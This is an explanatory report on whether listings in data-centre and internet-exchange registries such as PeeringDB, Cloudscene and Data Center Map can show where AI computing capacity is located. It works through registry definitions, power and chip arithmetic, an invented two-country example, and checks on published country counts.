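# Data-centre and internet-exchange registries as a guide to where AI computing capacity is

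## What the registries list and what AI compute is

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that holds computers together with the electricity supply, cooling and network links they need. An internet exchange point (IXP) is a shared switching site, usually inside a data centre, where separate networks exchange traffic. Public registries list thousands of both, with names, addresses and operators. Volunteers, companies and associations of exchange operators keep these lists, mostly so that network engineers can find places to connect and customers can find space to rent. People who want to know which countries could run artificial intelligence within their own borders also count the entries.

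People who use these registries to locate AI compute are looking for the capacity of installed chips built for AI. A count of buildings is a proxy for that capacity only to the extent that buildings and chips are correlated, and most of the registries were created for other purposes.

### Kinds of data centre

Data centres differ mainly in who owns the machines. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and many customers bring their own equipment. A small customer may take a few racks (the upright cabinets that hold servers), while a large one leases whole halls for years and pays by the megawatt. An enterprise data centre serves a single organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, which has little reason to advertise the address. Hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) build very large sites for their own services and their cloud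 customers. One such site can draw from about 20 megawatts to several hundred. A dedicated AI site is built mainly to hold AI chips, which are often packed so densely that they need liquid cooling.

The categories overlap. Hyperscalers also rent halls from colocation companies, and NVIDIA certifies colocation sites to house its customers' AI systems, under a programme described on its *DGX-Ready Colocation Data Centers* page.

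### Why networks meet in particular buildings

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. When one of them has traffic for another, it can pay a third network to carry it, or the two can connect directly, which engineers call peering. An exchange makes direct connection cheap. *On the importance of Internet eXchange Points for today's Internet ecosystem* (Chatzis, Smaragdakis and Feldmann, 2013) describes how a network joins one. The network needs a public identifying number. It brings a router to the exchange's building, plugs one port into the exchange's switch and another into the line back to its own equipment, and uses a standard protocol to announce which addresses it can reach. It pays for the line and the port but usually not for the volume of traffic. Two participants that exchange a lot of traffic often run a private link between their routers instead.

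When networks connect at an exchange, local traffic stays local, delays shrink, and the networks pay third parties less. Each network that joins makes the building more useful to the next, so connections concentrate at a few addresses in each city. Commercially minded exchange operators put their switches in data centres for the backup power, cooling and controlled entry. Chatzis and colleagues point out that an exchange may be a single switch in a basement or a system spread over several data centres, like DE-CIX in Frankfurt. An exchange is therefore good evidence that networks meet in a city, but it indicates very little about how much computing happens nearby.

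### PeeringDB

The registry researchers use most for this purpose is PeeringDB, a free database of networks, exchanges and the buildings where they connect. Sune Christesen of the directory Data Center Map dates its founding to 2004 (Christesen (2023), in *Data Center Databases*). Volunteers run the nonprofit and sponsors fund it, according to a slide deck by its vice president (Morina (2026), in *PeeringDB Updates (YoY) & Engaging with the Product Committee*). Its stated audience is the people who arrange connections between networks.

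Those people enter the data themselves and have good reason to keep it current. Cloudflare, which operates a network in more than 125 countries, requires every network that peers with it to maintain a complete PeeringDB entry, because it uses those entries to configure connections automatically. In *Global Internet public peering capacity of interconnection*, Loye, Mouysset and colleagues (2022) counted 12,689 networks that reported a presence at an exchange, and noted that exchanges' management software now uploads most of the data.

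PeeringDB lists buildings as "facilities", a term both wider and narrower than "data centre". Its data ownership policy defines a facility as a public, centralised location that houses tenants' computing and networking equipment, but a bare meet-me room, where tenants run cables to one another, also qualifies (PeeringDB, 2020). Some facilities are much smaller than data centres, according to PeeringDB's *Glossary*. In March 2026, after a request to list manholes, the developers let operators mark a facility as having no power (PeeringDB, *Release Notes and Schedule*).

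The word "public" narrows the definition. In the thread *Lack of NREN support* on PeeringDB's governance mailing list, a network operator complained that the sites hosting its equipment did not meet the criteria for listing, even though carriers relied on PeeringDB to find them. Enterprise data centres, and campuses that hyperscalers or AI companies keep for themselves, also fall outside the definition, however large they are.

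PeeringDB checks new facility entries only lightly. Under the rules that Malayter, Nipper and Snijders set out in *Admin Committee Guidelines and Criteria for Approving Networks, IXPs, and Facilities*, a facility is a physical place where two or more networks or exchanges interconnect. An operator with one site already in PeeringDB can add another at once, even before the new site has a customer. Other users can propose a building whose owner doesn't know about PeeringDB, and it goes in when three users attest that it exists. If nobody then claims the building or declares a presence there, the administrators delete the entry after 90 days. Part of this procedure still needed new software when the guidelines were written. The checks cover existence and interconnection, but not size.

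Nor does the form ask about it. The only required items are a company name and a full street address, according to PeeringDB's *HOWTO* for facility operators. PeeringDB also publishes a fictional example record with every field on show:

- names, website, logo, street address, map coordinates and two telephone-industry location codes
- technical and sales contacts, and free-text notes
- whether the operator owns the property
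- whether separate substations feed the site, and which voltages are available
- the exchanges, networks and carriers present

PeeringDB's facility records have no fields for megawatts, racks or chips, and none of the 2026 releases up to 6 November added one. PeeringDB's *More Details on Facilities* announced an earlier release that added the ownership and electrical items as search filters. These describe the type of supply and not its quantity, so a telecoms closet and a 100-megawatt campus could have identical entries. An operator could type a power figure into the notes, but it doesn't have to, and a program that counts records would miss it.

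Exchange records are similar. The example in Morina's slides is the record for Equinix Ashburn, in Virginia, which lists its city, contacts, service terms, 339 connected networks and three buildings. The nearest thing to a measure of size in PeeringDB is the speed of each network's port at each exchange. Loye and colleagues added port speeds together to get an upper limit on the traffic that could pass between networks. Port speeds measure bandwidth rather than computing capacity, and a cluster of AI chips that trains a model for weeks may send little of its internal traffic outside.

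### The exchange directories

Two other registries cover exchanges only. Packet Clearing House (PCH), which helps new exchanges to form and supplies them with switches, has kept a worldwide directory of exchanges since 1994. *Good Practices in Internet Exchange Point Documentation* (Woodcock, 2007) describes frequent requests to PCH from governments, researchers and international bodies for statistics on the size and growth of the internet. PCH compiles the entries itself. In a discussion among network operators, *Listing or google map of peering exchange*, a contributor from PCH said that its staff verify the directory independently, but conceded that it is not always up to date.

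Each record in Packet Clearing House's *Internet Exchange Point Datasets* gives the exchange's country, city and coordinates, its status and founding date, the number of participants, and peak and average traffic. In PCH's published sample, two Melbourne exchanges have the same latitude and longitude, which suggests that the coordinates mark the city rather than the building.

Euro-IX, an association of exchange operators, runs the IXP Database (IXPDB). It collects the data automatically from the exchanges' management systems, with almost no manual entry. According to Euro-IX's *IXP Report 2021*, this happens every hour. The records cover members, capacity, traffic and equipment, including the makers of the switches. The export from SFMIX, an exchange in the San Francisco area, lists a Juniper MX150 and a Nokia 7750 in a named building in Santa Clara. These machines move traffic between networks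 and do not run AI models.

The directories differ even in how many exchanges they list. Leo Vegoda, who has been a product manager for both PeeringDB and IXPDB, found 1,092 exchanges in IXPDB, 1,192 in PCH's directory and 1,226 in PeeringDB (*Counting IXPs and IXP Databases*). Some of the gap comes from policy, since PCH includes closed and planned exchanges, while PeeringDB removes an exchange when it stops operating.

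### Commercial directories

Companies that list data centres want to help buyers find sellers, or to sell the data, and their records come closer to describing a building's size. Data Center Map started in 2007 as a spare-time project, when no central list existed. According to its *About our Data*, operators add and update their own listings as marketing, and staff fill gaps from other databases, their own searches and readers' tips. Data Center Map covers colocation and cloud operators, some cryptocurrency miners and selected hyperscalers, but no enterprise or government sites.

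Its records have fields for power in megawatts, floor space, year of opening and energy efficiency, but the operator or the staff have not always filled them in. At one count, 3,309 of 9,529 listings (about 35%) had a power figure. The number of listings also differs from the number of buildings. A campus with four data centres produces five listings, one for the campus and one for each data centre, and the database includes sites still under construction and land that a company has bought but not built on.

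The entrepreneur Bevan Slattery launched Cloudscene in September 2016 as a free directory (Worthington (2017), in *The free colocation data center directory born from years of industry 'frustration'*). It initially listed more than 4,700 data centres. A record includes power, security features, building size and contact details (DatacenterDynamics, *Cloudscene launches comprehensive data center and cloud directory*). Cloudscene's main aim is to be a "procurement tool" (Christesen (2023), in *Cloudscene*).

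Baxtel also began as a hobby project, which Eric Bell started in 2015 to practise programming. It now earns money from advertising and consulting, and accepts contributions from users (Baxtel's *About us*). The company says it researches sites one by one and tracks more than 9,800, and it advertises current and planned megawatts for each.

A megawatt figure in a directory still needs a source. DC Hub, another commercial directory, lists *PeeringDB Example Facility South* as an operational data centre in Antarctica with a reported capacity of 3.0 megawatts. The site is one of the fictional examples that PeeringDB uses to illustrate its forms, and PeeringDB has no field that could have supplied the capacity figure.

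### AI compute and its units

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but far less efficiently. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) defines AI compute broadly, including the software, storage, memory and networking around the chips. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, counts only the capacity of the AI-specialised chips at a site, which is easier to measure. The narrower meaning is the one that matters for testing a registry, because every data centre holds computers of some sort.

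Accelerators are used for training, which builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over many passes through data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but the OECD notes that inference usually needs more over a system's lifetime, because developers train a model a few times and users run it constantly. A country can therefore have a lot of AI compute but no cluster large enough to train a leading model.

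Because accelerators differ so much in speed, a plain count of chips misleads. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the hardware's rated speed:

H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

For example, a site with 10,000 older chips rated at half an H100 each and 2,000 newer ones rated at two and a half each has 12,000 chips but 10,000 H100-equivalents, 5,000 from each group. The unit doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or the hours the chips sit idle, and a chip's rating depends on the numerical precision used to compare speeds.

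A site's power capacity can also help estimate its AI compute. IT power is the electrical power, in megawatts, available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Wood Mackenzie's *Data center dataset schema and definitions* distinguishes it from utility capacity, which includes those overheads. The ratio of total power to IT power is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). At a PUE of 1.25, a site that draws 125 megawatts from the grid has 100 megawatts for computing equipment. That equipment may be AI accelerators or servers storing e-mail, so IT power gives only an upper limit on the site's AI compute.

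### Why governments want country figures

A registry count used to compare countries' AI compute is a proxy, an easily observed substitute for the quantity one wants to know. Governments have turned to proxies because they lacked direct figures. In 2023 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, concluded that no country had sufficient data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. Many governments had published AI strategies without establishing whether they had the machines to carry them out. The OECD also worried about widening gaps between countries, and about security and sovereignty, since a state has most legal control over machines on its own territory. It was also unclear what counted as "domestic" compute, because a foreign company may own a data centre in the country and a national firm may rent chips abroad.

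The OECD committee approved that text in December 2022, so the finding dates from about the time ChatGPT appeared and is not evidence of what governments know in late 2026.

The same document shows that countries can rank differently by number of machines than by computing performance. In the November 2022 edition of the Top500, a voluntary list of the world's fastest supercomputers, China had 32% of the machines and the United States 25%. When the OECD added up the machines' measured performance instead, the United States had 44%, Japan 13% and China 11%. This correction was possible because the Top500 lists each machine's speed. PeeringDB lists a facility's address but not its computing performance, so a count of its facilities can't be corrected in the same way.

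## Why a listed site might hold AI chips, and why it might not

A count of listed addresses is some evidence of AI compute, because accelerators need a building with electricity, cooling and a network connection, and registries list such buildings. But treating a listing as a sign of AI compute means assuming that the building exists, that it could power and cool accelerators, that somebody has installed some, and that those accelerators run AI.

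### From an address to working chips

A listing usually corresponds to a real place, with exceptions such as the two fictional example records that PeeringDB files under Antarctica. When Mitchell, in *Measuring Data Center Growth*, ranked places by PeeringDB data centres per head, Antarctica came first, with two data centres and no inhabitants. Those two are presumably the fictional records. (Mitchell gave the "official" first place to Liechtenstein.)

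A real listing may cover only part of a building. PeeringDB has fields for a floor and a suite, so two operators in the same tower can each have a record. A listed facility can also be tiny. To show how the approval rules work, Malayter and colleagues give the example of a basement closet in "Nowhere, WV", where four internet providers connect their networks. The closet qualifies as a facility even though the building's owner knows nothing about interconnection and has no plans to market the space.

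A full-sized data centre has power and cooling, but often too little in any one rack for AI servers. According to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and the best arrangement puts four of them in a rack, which together draw up to 40.8 kilowatts. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 data centre owners and operators online for *Global Data Center Survey 2026* and found that the most common density was 4 to 5 kilowatts per rack, less than half of what one such server can draw.

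Operators can make up for weak power or cooling by using more floor space. NVIDIA's guide also allows one server per rack, which spreads 32 servers over 32 racks instead of eight. The servers must still be fairly close together, because no cable in the fast network that joins them may be longer than 50 metres. Newer hardware is harder to fit into an old building. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports about 140 kilowatts per rack at the company's AI site near Atlanta, a density that requires liquid cooling. An ordinary data centre can therefore take some accelerators, but a large cluster of current chips needs a building designed or rebuilt for it.

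Even where accelerators would fit, the operator or its customers may not have bought any. In the 2026 survey, 76% of facilities had no rack of 30 kilowatts or more. This figure is only a rough guide to how many sites lack accelerators, since a rack with one or two H100 servers draws just 10 to 20 kilowatts. The survey also counts small and very large sites equally.

A powerful rack isn't necessarily an AI rack either. When Donnellan and colleagues asked what drove the densest racks at each site, about 60% of respondents named enterprise software such as databases, 21% named training generative AI models, and 21% named running them. Respondents could choose several answers, so the two AI groups overlap to an unknown extent. Some also named scientific computing, virtual desktops and video rendering, all of which can use GPUs. A year earlier, the Uptime Institute, which runs the survey, reported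 that about a third of owners and operators did some AI training or inference, much of it at an early stage. That is a share of operators rather than sites, and an operator with twenty buildings may do its AI work in one.

### The formula behind the proxy

A country's AI compute is a sum over all its sites:

AI compute = sum over sites of (IT power × share of IT power feeding accelerators × compute per megawatt)

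The share includes the chips, the rest of each AI server, and the network that joins the servers. Compute per megawatt depends mainly on which generation of chip the site holds. A registry provides none of these three quantities, only a count of the sites that somebody has listed.

A country's total AI compute is its number of sites multiplied by the average AI compute per site. A count of sites therefore ranks two countries correctly if their averages differ by a smaller factor than their counts do. For example, a country with three times as many sites as another has more AI compute as long as its average site has more than a third as much.

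Averages can easily differ by more than that, because sites vary so much in size. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centres with a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, but only about 140, or about 1%, above 100 megawatts. Companies have built much larger campuses since then. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 megawatts each, and the largest exceed 1,000 megawatts. A 1,000-megawatt site has ten thousand times the power of a 0.1-megawatt site, but each counts as one site.

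The share of a site's power that feeds accelerators also varies, from close to zero in a telecoms room to close to one on a campus built for AI. This share tends to be higher at sites with more power, since those built for AI are among the largest, so AI compute is concentrated in fewer places than power capacity is. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) classes only 4% of the facilities it covers as AI-oriented, with a projected 29% of power capacity by 2030.

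### An invented example

Suppose country A has 120 listed sites with 2 megawatts of IT power each, and 3% of this power feeds accelerators. Country B has six listed sites of the same kind, plus a 300-megawatt campus that its owner built for AI and never listed, where 95% of the power feeds accelerators. Both countries use only H100 chips. These figures are all made up except the power each chip needs.

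An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that switches, storage and management machines outside the servers add 14%, which brings the total to about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per H100, or roughly 690 chips per megawatt. Epoch AI took the 14% from a reference design for a newer generation of chips, but NVIDIA's figures for H100s give almost the same total. NVIDIA expects a complete installation with 1,016 H100s to draw about 1.44 megawatts at peak, or 1.42 kilowatts per chip.

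| | Country A, listed sites | Country B, listed sites | Country B, unlisted campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 120 | 6 | 1 |
| IT power per site | 2 MW | 2 MW | 300 MW |
| Total IT power | 240 MW | 12 MW | 300 MW |
| Share feeding accelerators | 3% | 3% | 95% |
| Power feeding accelerators | 7.2 MW | 0.36 MW | 285 MW |
| H100 chips | about 5,000 | about 250 | about 197,000 |

Country A has 20 times as many listings as country B, but country B has about 40 times as many chips. Better data on the listed sites wouldn't change which country has more chips, because even if every site in country A used all its power for accelerators, the country would have about 166,000 chips, still fewer than country B.

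The registry lists six of country B's seven sites, or 86%, which is good coverage by the usual test. But those six sites have only 4% of the country's IT power and about 0.1% of its accelerators. A researcher who checked the registry against a complete list of buildings would find only one missing, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the count was safe to use.

The example assumes that the megawatts are IT power. If they were total site power, then at the PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI uses for large AI sites at peak load, both countries' chip numbers would fall by nearly 30% and their ranking would stay the same. In a real comparison the ranking could change, because operators in one country might advertise total power while those in the other advertise IT power.

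### False positives and false negatives

Some listed sites have little or no AI compute, so using a listing as a test for it produces false positives. Many of these sites are places where networks meet, and a meet-me room can serve hundreds of networks without containing any accelerators. Others are mostly offices. Malayter and colleagues give the example of a landlord who leases basement suites to four carriers but makes most of the building's income from offices upstairs. The landlord can get the building listed by adding a page about interconnection to its website.

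Storage is harder to separate out because, as *Compute at Scale* points out, most data centres offer both storage and processing, and archive-only buildings are a niche. Storage is therefore more likely to use a large part of a site's power, leaving less for accelerators, than to take up the whole site. Companies that deliver video and web pages also keep copies of popular files on servers near users, often in the same buildings as exchanges. These servers can fill a lot of space in a well-connected building without running any AI.

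A false negative is a site with AI compute and no listing. The most important are the campuses that companies build for their own use, which fall outside PeeringDB's definition of a facility. Their owners would also gain little from a listing. Unlike colocation companies, which earn money when other networks find their buildings, they have no space to let, and they can run their own fibre to the nearest large city and connect to other networks there.

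Such a site is rarely secret. Microsoft publishes articles and aerial photographs of its Atlanta site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the cooling equipment of a large AI site has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. It is much harder to find out from outside who uses the chips.

A listed building can also contain a large cluster that the registry doesn't show. *Compute at Scale* concluded in 2023 that companies' AI clusters most likely occupied only parts of larger data centres. When a hyperscaler or an AI company leases a hall in a colocation building, the registry may well list the building, but its count of sites does not change when the chips arrive.

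A false positive and a false negative each change a count of sites by one, but they can have very different effects on total capacity. A registry could list hundreds of telecoms closets and do little harm once someone had attached power figures, because each closet adds almost nothing to the total. Leaving out one large campus can remove nearly the whole total, as in country B. To correct for missing sites, *Compute at Scale* took one directory's 2,200 colocation sites, assumed that colocation made up 40% of all data centres, and estimated about 5,500 worldwide. This kind of correction improves the count but doesn't show how large the missing sites are.

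### Exchange points and the location of AI

An exchange consists of switches, so it has no AI compute of its own. It is a sign of AI compute only if chips tend to be near the places where networks meet. The case for this is stronger for inference than for training.

*Inference.* Network delays matter when a person is waiting for a model's answer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) contrasts training, which takes weeks, with user-facing inference, which has to respond in seconds or less. Batch jobs have no such limit because nobody is waiting for them. A provider that connects at an exchange in the user's city can send its answers directly to the user's internet company. Where networks don't connect locally, traffic can take a long detour. Kreitem (2026), in *The Peering Disconnect*, a paper for the Internet Society in favour of local exchanges,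 gives the example of traffic that travels 12,000 kilometres to Amsterdam to cross a street in Lusaka, with a delay of about 150 milliseconds.

Large companies behave as if such connections are worth having. Hernández, in *Public Peering Remains Important in the Hyperscale Era*, added up port speeds in PeeringDB and found Amazon at 263 exchanges, Microsoft at 210 and Google at 179. Hernández also notes that companies that deliver content increasingly put computing, stored copies of that content and network connections in the same city buildings. Exchange operators and colocation companies argue that such connections are useful for AI in particular. DE-CIX (2025) announced that more than 50 networks relevant to AI, including companies that rent out GPUs, had connected to its exchanges, though these are little more than 1% of the roughly 4,000 networks it connects. Equinix sells a service for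 running models close to users. Both companies profit if customers believe that nearness matters.

The benefit of placing AI chips near users depends on how long the model takes to write an answer. Epoch AI compares that time with the network delay. Signals in fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so an answer takes 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York, and about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo. At 100 words per second, a leading model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words, so on these figures distance hardly affects the total wait.

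The comparison is too favourable to distant sites in two ways. Users see the first words of an answer long before the last, and they notice the wait for those first words most. Real connections are also slower than the straight-line figure suggests. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) estimates delay from distance, but lists routing, congestion, undersea cables and which networks peer with each other as further factors in the true delay. *GORGO* (2026) puts the network delay between cloud regions at between 10 milliseconds and one second.

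Queues for busy chips can delay an answer more than distance does. Over three days, *WANSpec* (2026) timed how long a small Claude model took to start answering in different regions of Amazon's cloud. Some regions were so busy that a request could get a faster start on another continent, though the typical wait was still shortest when the request stayed in its own region.

These measurements suggest that a nearby site usually saves a fraction of a second. That matters in a driverless car or a fast game, and it adds up when a program makes many calls one after another. For most written answers the difference is minor, and users can get good service from chips in another country. But *InFactPlanner* (2026) forecasts that as AI spreads into robots and factories, many small and medium-sized sites near users will join the very large central ones. If so, listed city data centres will become a better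 guide to where inference happens than they are now.

No user waits for a training run, and a large one needs more power than most cities can spare. Epoch AI therefore argues that power largely determines where companies build AI data centres. It expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American power generation, but about 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Within the United States, companies have favoured states such as Texas that have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

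Microsoft similarly explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it built its second large training site far from the first because of the land and power available. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift from older data centres spread out to be near users towards clusters of AI sites where energy is plentiful. The study used language models to extract companies' plans and motives from corporate, policy and media texts, so its finding depends partly on what companies choose to announce.

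Ample power and large exchanges are sometimes found in the same place. Chen and colleagues count good fibre networks among the attractions of the new clusters, and they name Virginia, home of the large Ashburn exchange, as one of the main hubs. Atlanta has two of the 30 exchanges where the big content and cloud networks have the most capacity, according to Hernández. Someone using exchanges to find AI sites would have correctly picked Atlanta, although Microsoft says it chose the site for its reliable grid power. They would have missed Louisiana, which has none of the 30 exchanges but is second only to Texas among American states in planned AI capacity.

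The size of an exchange mostly reflects how many people live nearby and what they watch. São Paulo's has the most capacity, about twice that of the next largest. Hernández attributes Brazil's strong position to its large online population, its appetite for local content and a tradition of open peering, and Canada's absence from the top 30 mainly to its small number of users, with no role for accelerators in either explanation.

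*Private networks.* A training run can spread over several sites, with heavy traffic between them. Each GPU works on a slice of the data and then shares its results with all the others, and if any connection is slow, the other GPUs sit idle. Microsoft therefore links its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites with its own network, for which it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre. This traffic bypasses the public exchanges, so the port speeds in PeeringDB don't include it. DE-CIX announced in 2025 that it would prepare its exchanges for training spread across several buildings in one metropolitan area, but this depended on software that equipment makers had not yet released.

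Ordinary user traffic is also moving partly off public exchanges. RIPE Labs' *Peering market at a glance* reports that networks increasingly supplement these exchanges with private links and with copies of files stored inside internet companies' own networks. Kreitem describes large networks shifting towards selected private partners, and the growth of remote peering, in which a network joins a distant exchange through a rented connection. A network in Nairobi can appear as a participant in Marseille without owning a machine there. An exchange's list of participants therefore doesn't show where their routers or chips are.

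### What registries are good for

These problems arise when a count of listed sites is used to measure AI computing capacity. The registries do have strengths as lists of places, and for many countries it would be hard to find a better starting point for the price.

PeeringDB is free to consult, although its rules forbid commercial use of the data. Anyone can download every record through its API, so a researcher can repeat somebody else's count exactly. Loye and colleagues note that the research group CAIDA has kept daily copies since 2010. Few other sources on data centres have so long a public history, and the copies show when a building was first listed.

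The registry also covers the world in a single format, which a national survey or a company's map of its own sites can't do. Mitchell found that 136 countries had gained new PeeringDB listings since July 2020, 21 of them for the first time. Loye and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with internet routing data, which found PeeringDB's membership records generally up to date and reasonably representative of different network types and regions. Hernández, who sits on the committee that administers PeeringDB, has fairly high confidence in the entries of the largest networks because most of them rely heavily on automation. Both judgements are about networks and their connections, so they don't establish that the list of buildings is complete.

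The street address and map coordinates are the most useful fields for finding AI compute. A researcher can use them to look for large cooling equipment on satellite images, search for building and electricity permits, or ask the operator how much power the site has. Other PeeringDB fields help decide which sites to check first. A high network count indicates that a building is a hub, and the organisation's name lets a researcher group a company's records and look up its published capacity.

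In the invented example, this approach would give 120 addresses to check in country A and six in country B. Someone who checked them all would learn that each site holds about 40 accelerators, which the count alone cannot show. The 300-megawatt campus would still be missing, and finding it would require starting from power, permits or satellite images instead of the registry.

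## Registry counts by country and tests of their accuracy

In July 2026 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, published Mitchell's country totals from PeeringDB: 1,380 data centres in the United States, 348 in Brazil, 330 in Germany, 248 in the United Kingdom and 245 in India. "Data centre" here means any PeeringDB facility, so the totals include telecoms closets and leave out the campuses that companies reserve for their own use.

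Since July 2020 the number of listings had grown by 115% in Asia, 85% in Africa, 73% in Oceania, 50% in the Americas and 36% in Europe. Saudi Arabia had the fastest growth of any country, from 2 listings to 22.

### New listings and new buildings

Saudi Arabia's listings grew by 1,000%, but it added only 20. The United States added 335, a rise of 32%, because it already had about 1,045. Eight of the ten fastest-growing countries had four listings or fewer in 2020, and all ten together added 157, less than half the American number. A single entry can change the growth rate sharply when a country starts with so few listings. Qatar went from one listing to six, a rise of 500%, and a seventh would have made it 600%.

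A new listing may also describe an old building. PeeringDB doesn't record when a facility opened, so a data centre that opened in 2005 counts as growth in 2024 if its operator registered it that year. Operators have the most reason to register a facility when other networks want to find them, which may be long after construction. Nine of Iceland's 20 listings appeared in the year to July 2026. One company could cause a jump like that by registering several existing buildings at once.

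A January 2025 snapshot of Data Center Map lists 35 data centres in Saudi Arabia, 13 more than PeeringDB listed a year and a half later, although some may not have been running yet. If operators register the data centres missing from PeeringDB, its count will show another large rise without any new construction.

A fall in listings is as ambiguous as a rise. Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland lost listings in the year to July 2026, and Australia had two fewer than a year earlier. Buildings may have closed, or administrators may have removed duplicates or unclaimed entries. Opening dates would help to distinguish new buildings from older ones that were only recently listed, but Data Center Map has them for only 3,721 of its 13,525 listings (28%).

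Some of Mitchell's figures need checking before anyone reuses them. The article gives 93 as both New Zealand's total and its additions since 2020, and lists 163 additions for Australia. Both New Zealand figures could be correct only if the country had no listings in 2020. In that case, Oceania's 73% growth rate and at least 256 additions would mean that it started with about 350 listings, nearly all in Australia. Australia would now have about 500 and rank second in the world, but it isn't in Mitchell's top five, so 163 and 93 are almost certainly totals. Tanzania's 15 has the same problem, and one of Mitchell's tables confirms that it is a total. Mitchell also counts 21 countries with their first listing but names 26 places, four of which are territories such as the Isle of Man. None of this affects the largest totals.

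Rankings per head are even more sensitive to small numbers. Antarctica comes first because of PeeringDB's two fictional records, and six of the top 15 places have only one listing. Saint Barthélemy, a Caribbean island of 11,000 people, ranks third with one listing. The Netherlands, which ranks 15th, is the only country in the top 15 with more than ten million people.

### Mainland China in PeeringDB

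Mitchell gives no figure for mainland China, but the article allows a rough estimate of fewer than about 70 listings. India, Indonesia and Japan have 2 to 3.5 times as many listings as Hong Kong, the next-highest place in Asia. If India's 245 is 3.5 times Hong Kong's total, Hong Kong has about 70, and mainland China ranks below it.

Other PeeringDB data are consistent with a low number of facilities in China, though they don't include a facility count. The Internet Society's *China IXP Tracker* (2026) shows 13 active exchanges in mainland China in May 2026, with 100 members in total. Ten of the 13 have no building listed. Only 1% of China's 5,183 active networks can exchange traffic through these exchanges, either as members or as customers of members, compared with an average of 50% across Asia. Few Chinese networks use the system that PeeringDB serves, so few Chinese data centres have a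 reason to register. Some of the existing records are also old. PeeringDB's *CN-IX-BJ*, the entry for a Beijing exchange, last changed in November 2017.

Commercial directories list far more data centres in mainland China than in Hong Kong. Cloudscene lists 449 on the mainland and 122 in Hong Kong, and Data Center Map's January 2025 snapshot lists 266 and 83. China's low position in PeeringDB therefore mostly reflects who uses the registry, and is very weak evidence about Chinese computing.

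### Where the figure of 5,427 comes from

Business research and news articles often give a much higher American total of 5,427. In May 2026 the credit insurer Allianz Trade cited this figure in *AI is rewiring global trade* to help explain why American imports of AI-related goods had tripled since 2023. Cueto (2026) repeated it in an insurance magazine article, *US AI imports surge, report finds*, without naming an original source.

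The number comes from the commercial directory Cloudscene. Cargoson, which sells transport software, credited Cloudscene when it published the number in November 2025. Fleck (2026) also credited Cloudscene in *Which Countries Have The Most Data Centers?*, an article for the statistics company Statista, and warned that the count doesn't show how large the data centres are.

*Data Centers Around the World* (Daigle, 2021), a briefing for the US International Trade Commission, reports that the directory had just over 2,600 American data centres in January 2021, out of nearly 8,000 worldwide. Eland Cables' *The Growing Number of Data Centres Around the World* reproduces Statista's totals for 2022, which continue the same series. Oddly, the American total had doubled by March 2024, as Data Centre Solutions' *The United States counts 5,388 data centres* reported, but the totals for other large countries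 had hardly moved.

| | 2022 | March 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,701 | 5,388 | 5,427 |
| Germany | 487 | 520 | 529 |
| United Kingdom | 456 | 512 | 523 |
| China | 443 | 449 | 449 |
| Canada | 328 | 336 | 337 |

The rise of about 2,700 in Cloudscene's American total more likely reflects a change in how it collects or counts listings than construction on that scale. American companies were building quickly in those years, but Canada's total rose by only eight. After the jump, the American total rose by only 39 in 26 months, during a construction boom, and China's did not change. Cloudscene seems to have updated these lists very little since early 2024.

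The total has barely changed since March 2024, so it does little to explain why imports tripled over roughly the same period. Most of these sites are also unsuited to dense AI hardware. Cloudscene's page on the American market gives 5,389 data centres and about 14,900 megawatts of power for the colocation industry, which is less than 3 megawatts per data centre if the power figure covers all of them. The densest racks on offer supply 22 kilowatts, enough for two eight-chip H100 servers.

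### What counts as one data centre

Other counts for the United States fall between PeeringDB's 1,380 and Cloudscene's 5,427, though at least one is higher. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker* combined 5,774 building permits and public records with operators' lists and found 2,297 sites. Kadoa notes that published estimates run from about 1,400 to over 4,000, depending on whether they count colocation suites, carrier hotels (buildings where many telecoms companies connect) and company server rooms as separate facilities.

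Inflect's *Data Centers in United States*, another commercial directory, has at least six listings from four operators for one large building, 350 East Cermak Road in Chicago. Two of the six are Equinix sites. Separate listings make sense for customers because each operator sells its own space, but anyone who treats each listing as a building will count this one at least six times.

To make its counts consistent, Data Center Map defines a facility as an individual data centre with at least ten cabinets, whether it fills a building or only a few rooms. Campuses and multi-tenant buildings have their own listings, in addition to one for each facility inside them. Since the end of 2025 the company has published separate totals for physical locations and facilities.

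Suppose a company has a campus with four data centres, each in its own building, and six other companies each run one data centre in the same city tower. Data Center Map would count two locations and ten facilities, and the database would contain 12 listings. Someone who counted buildings would get five. All four numbers are correct, although the largest is six times the smallest.

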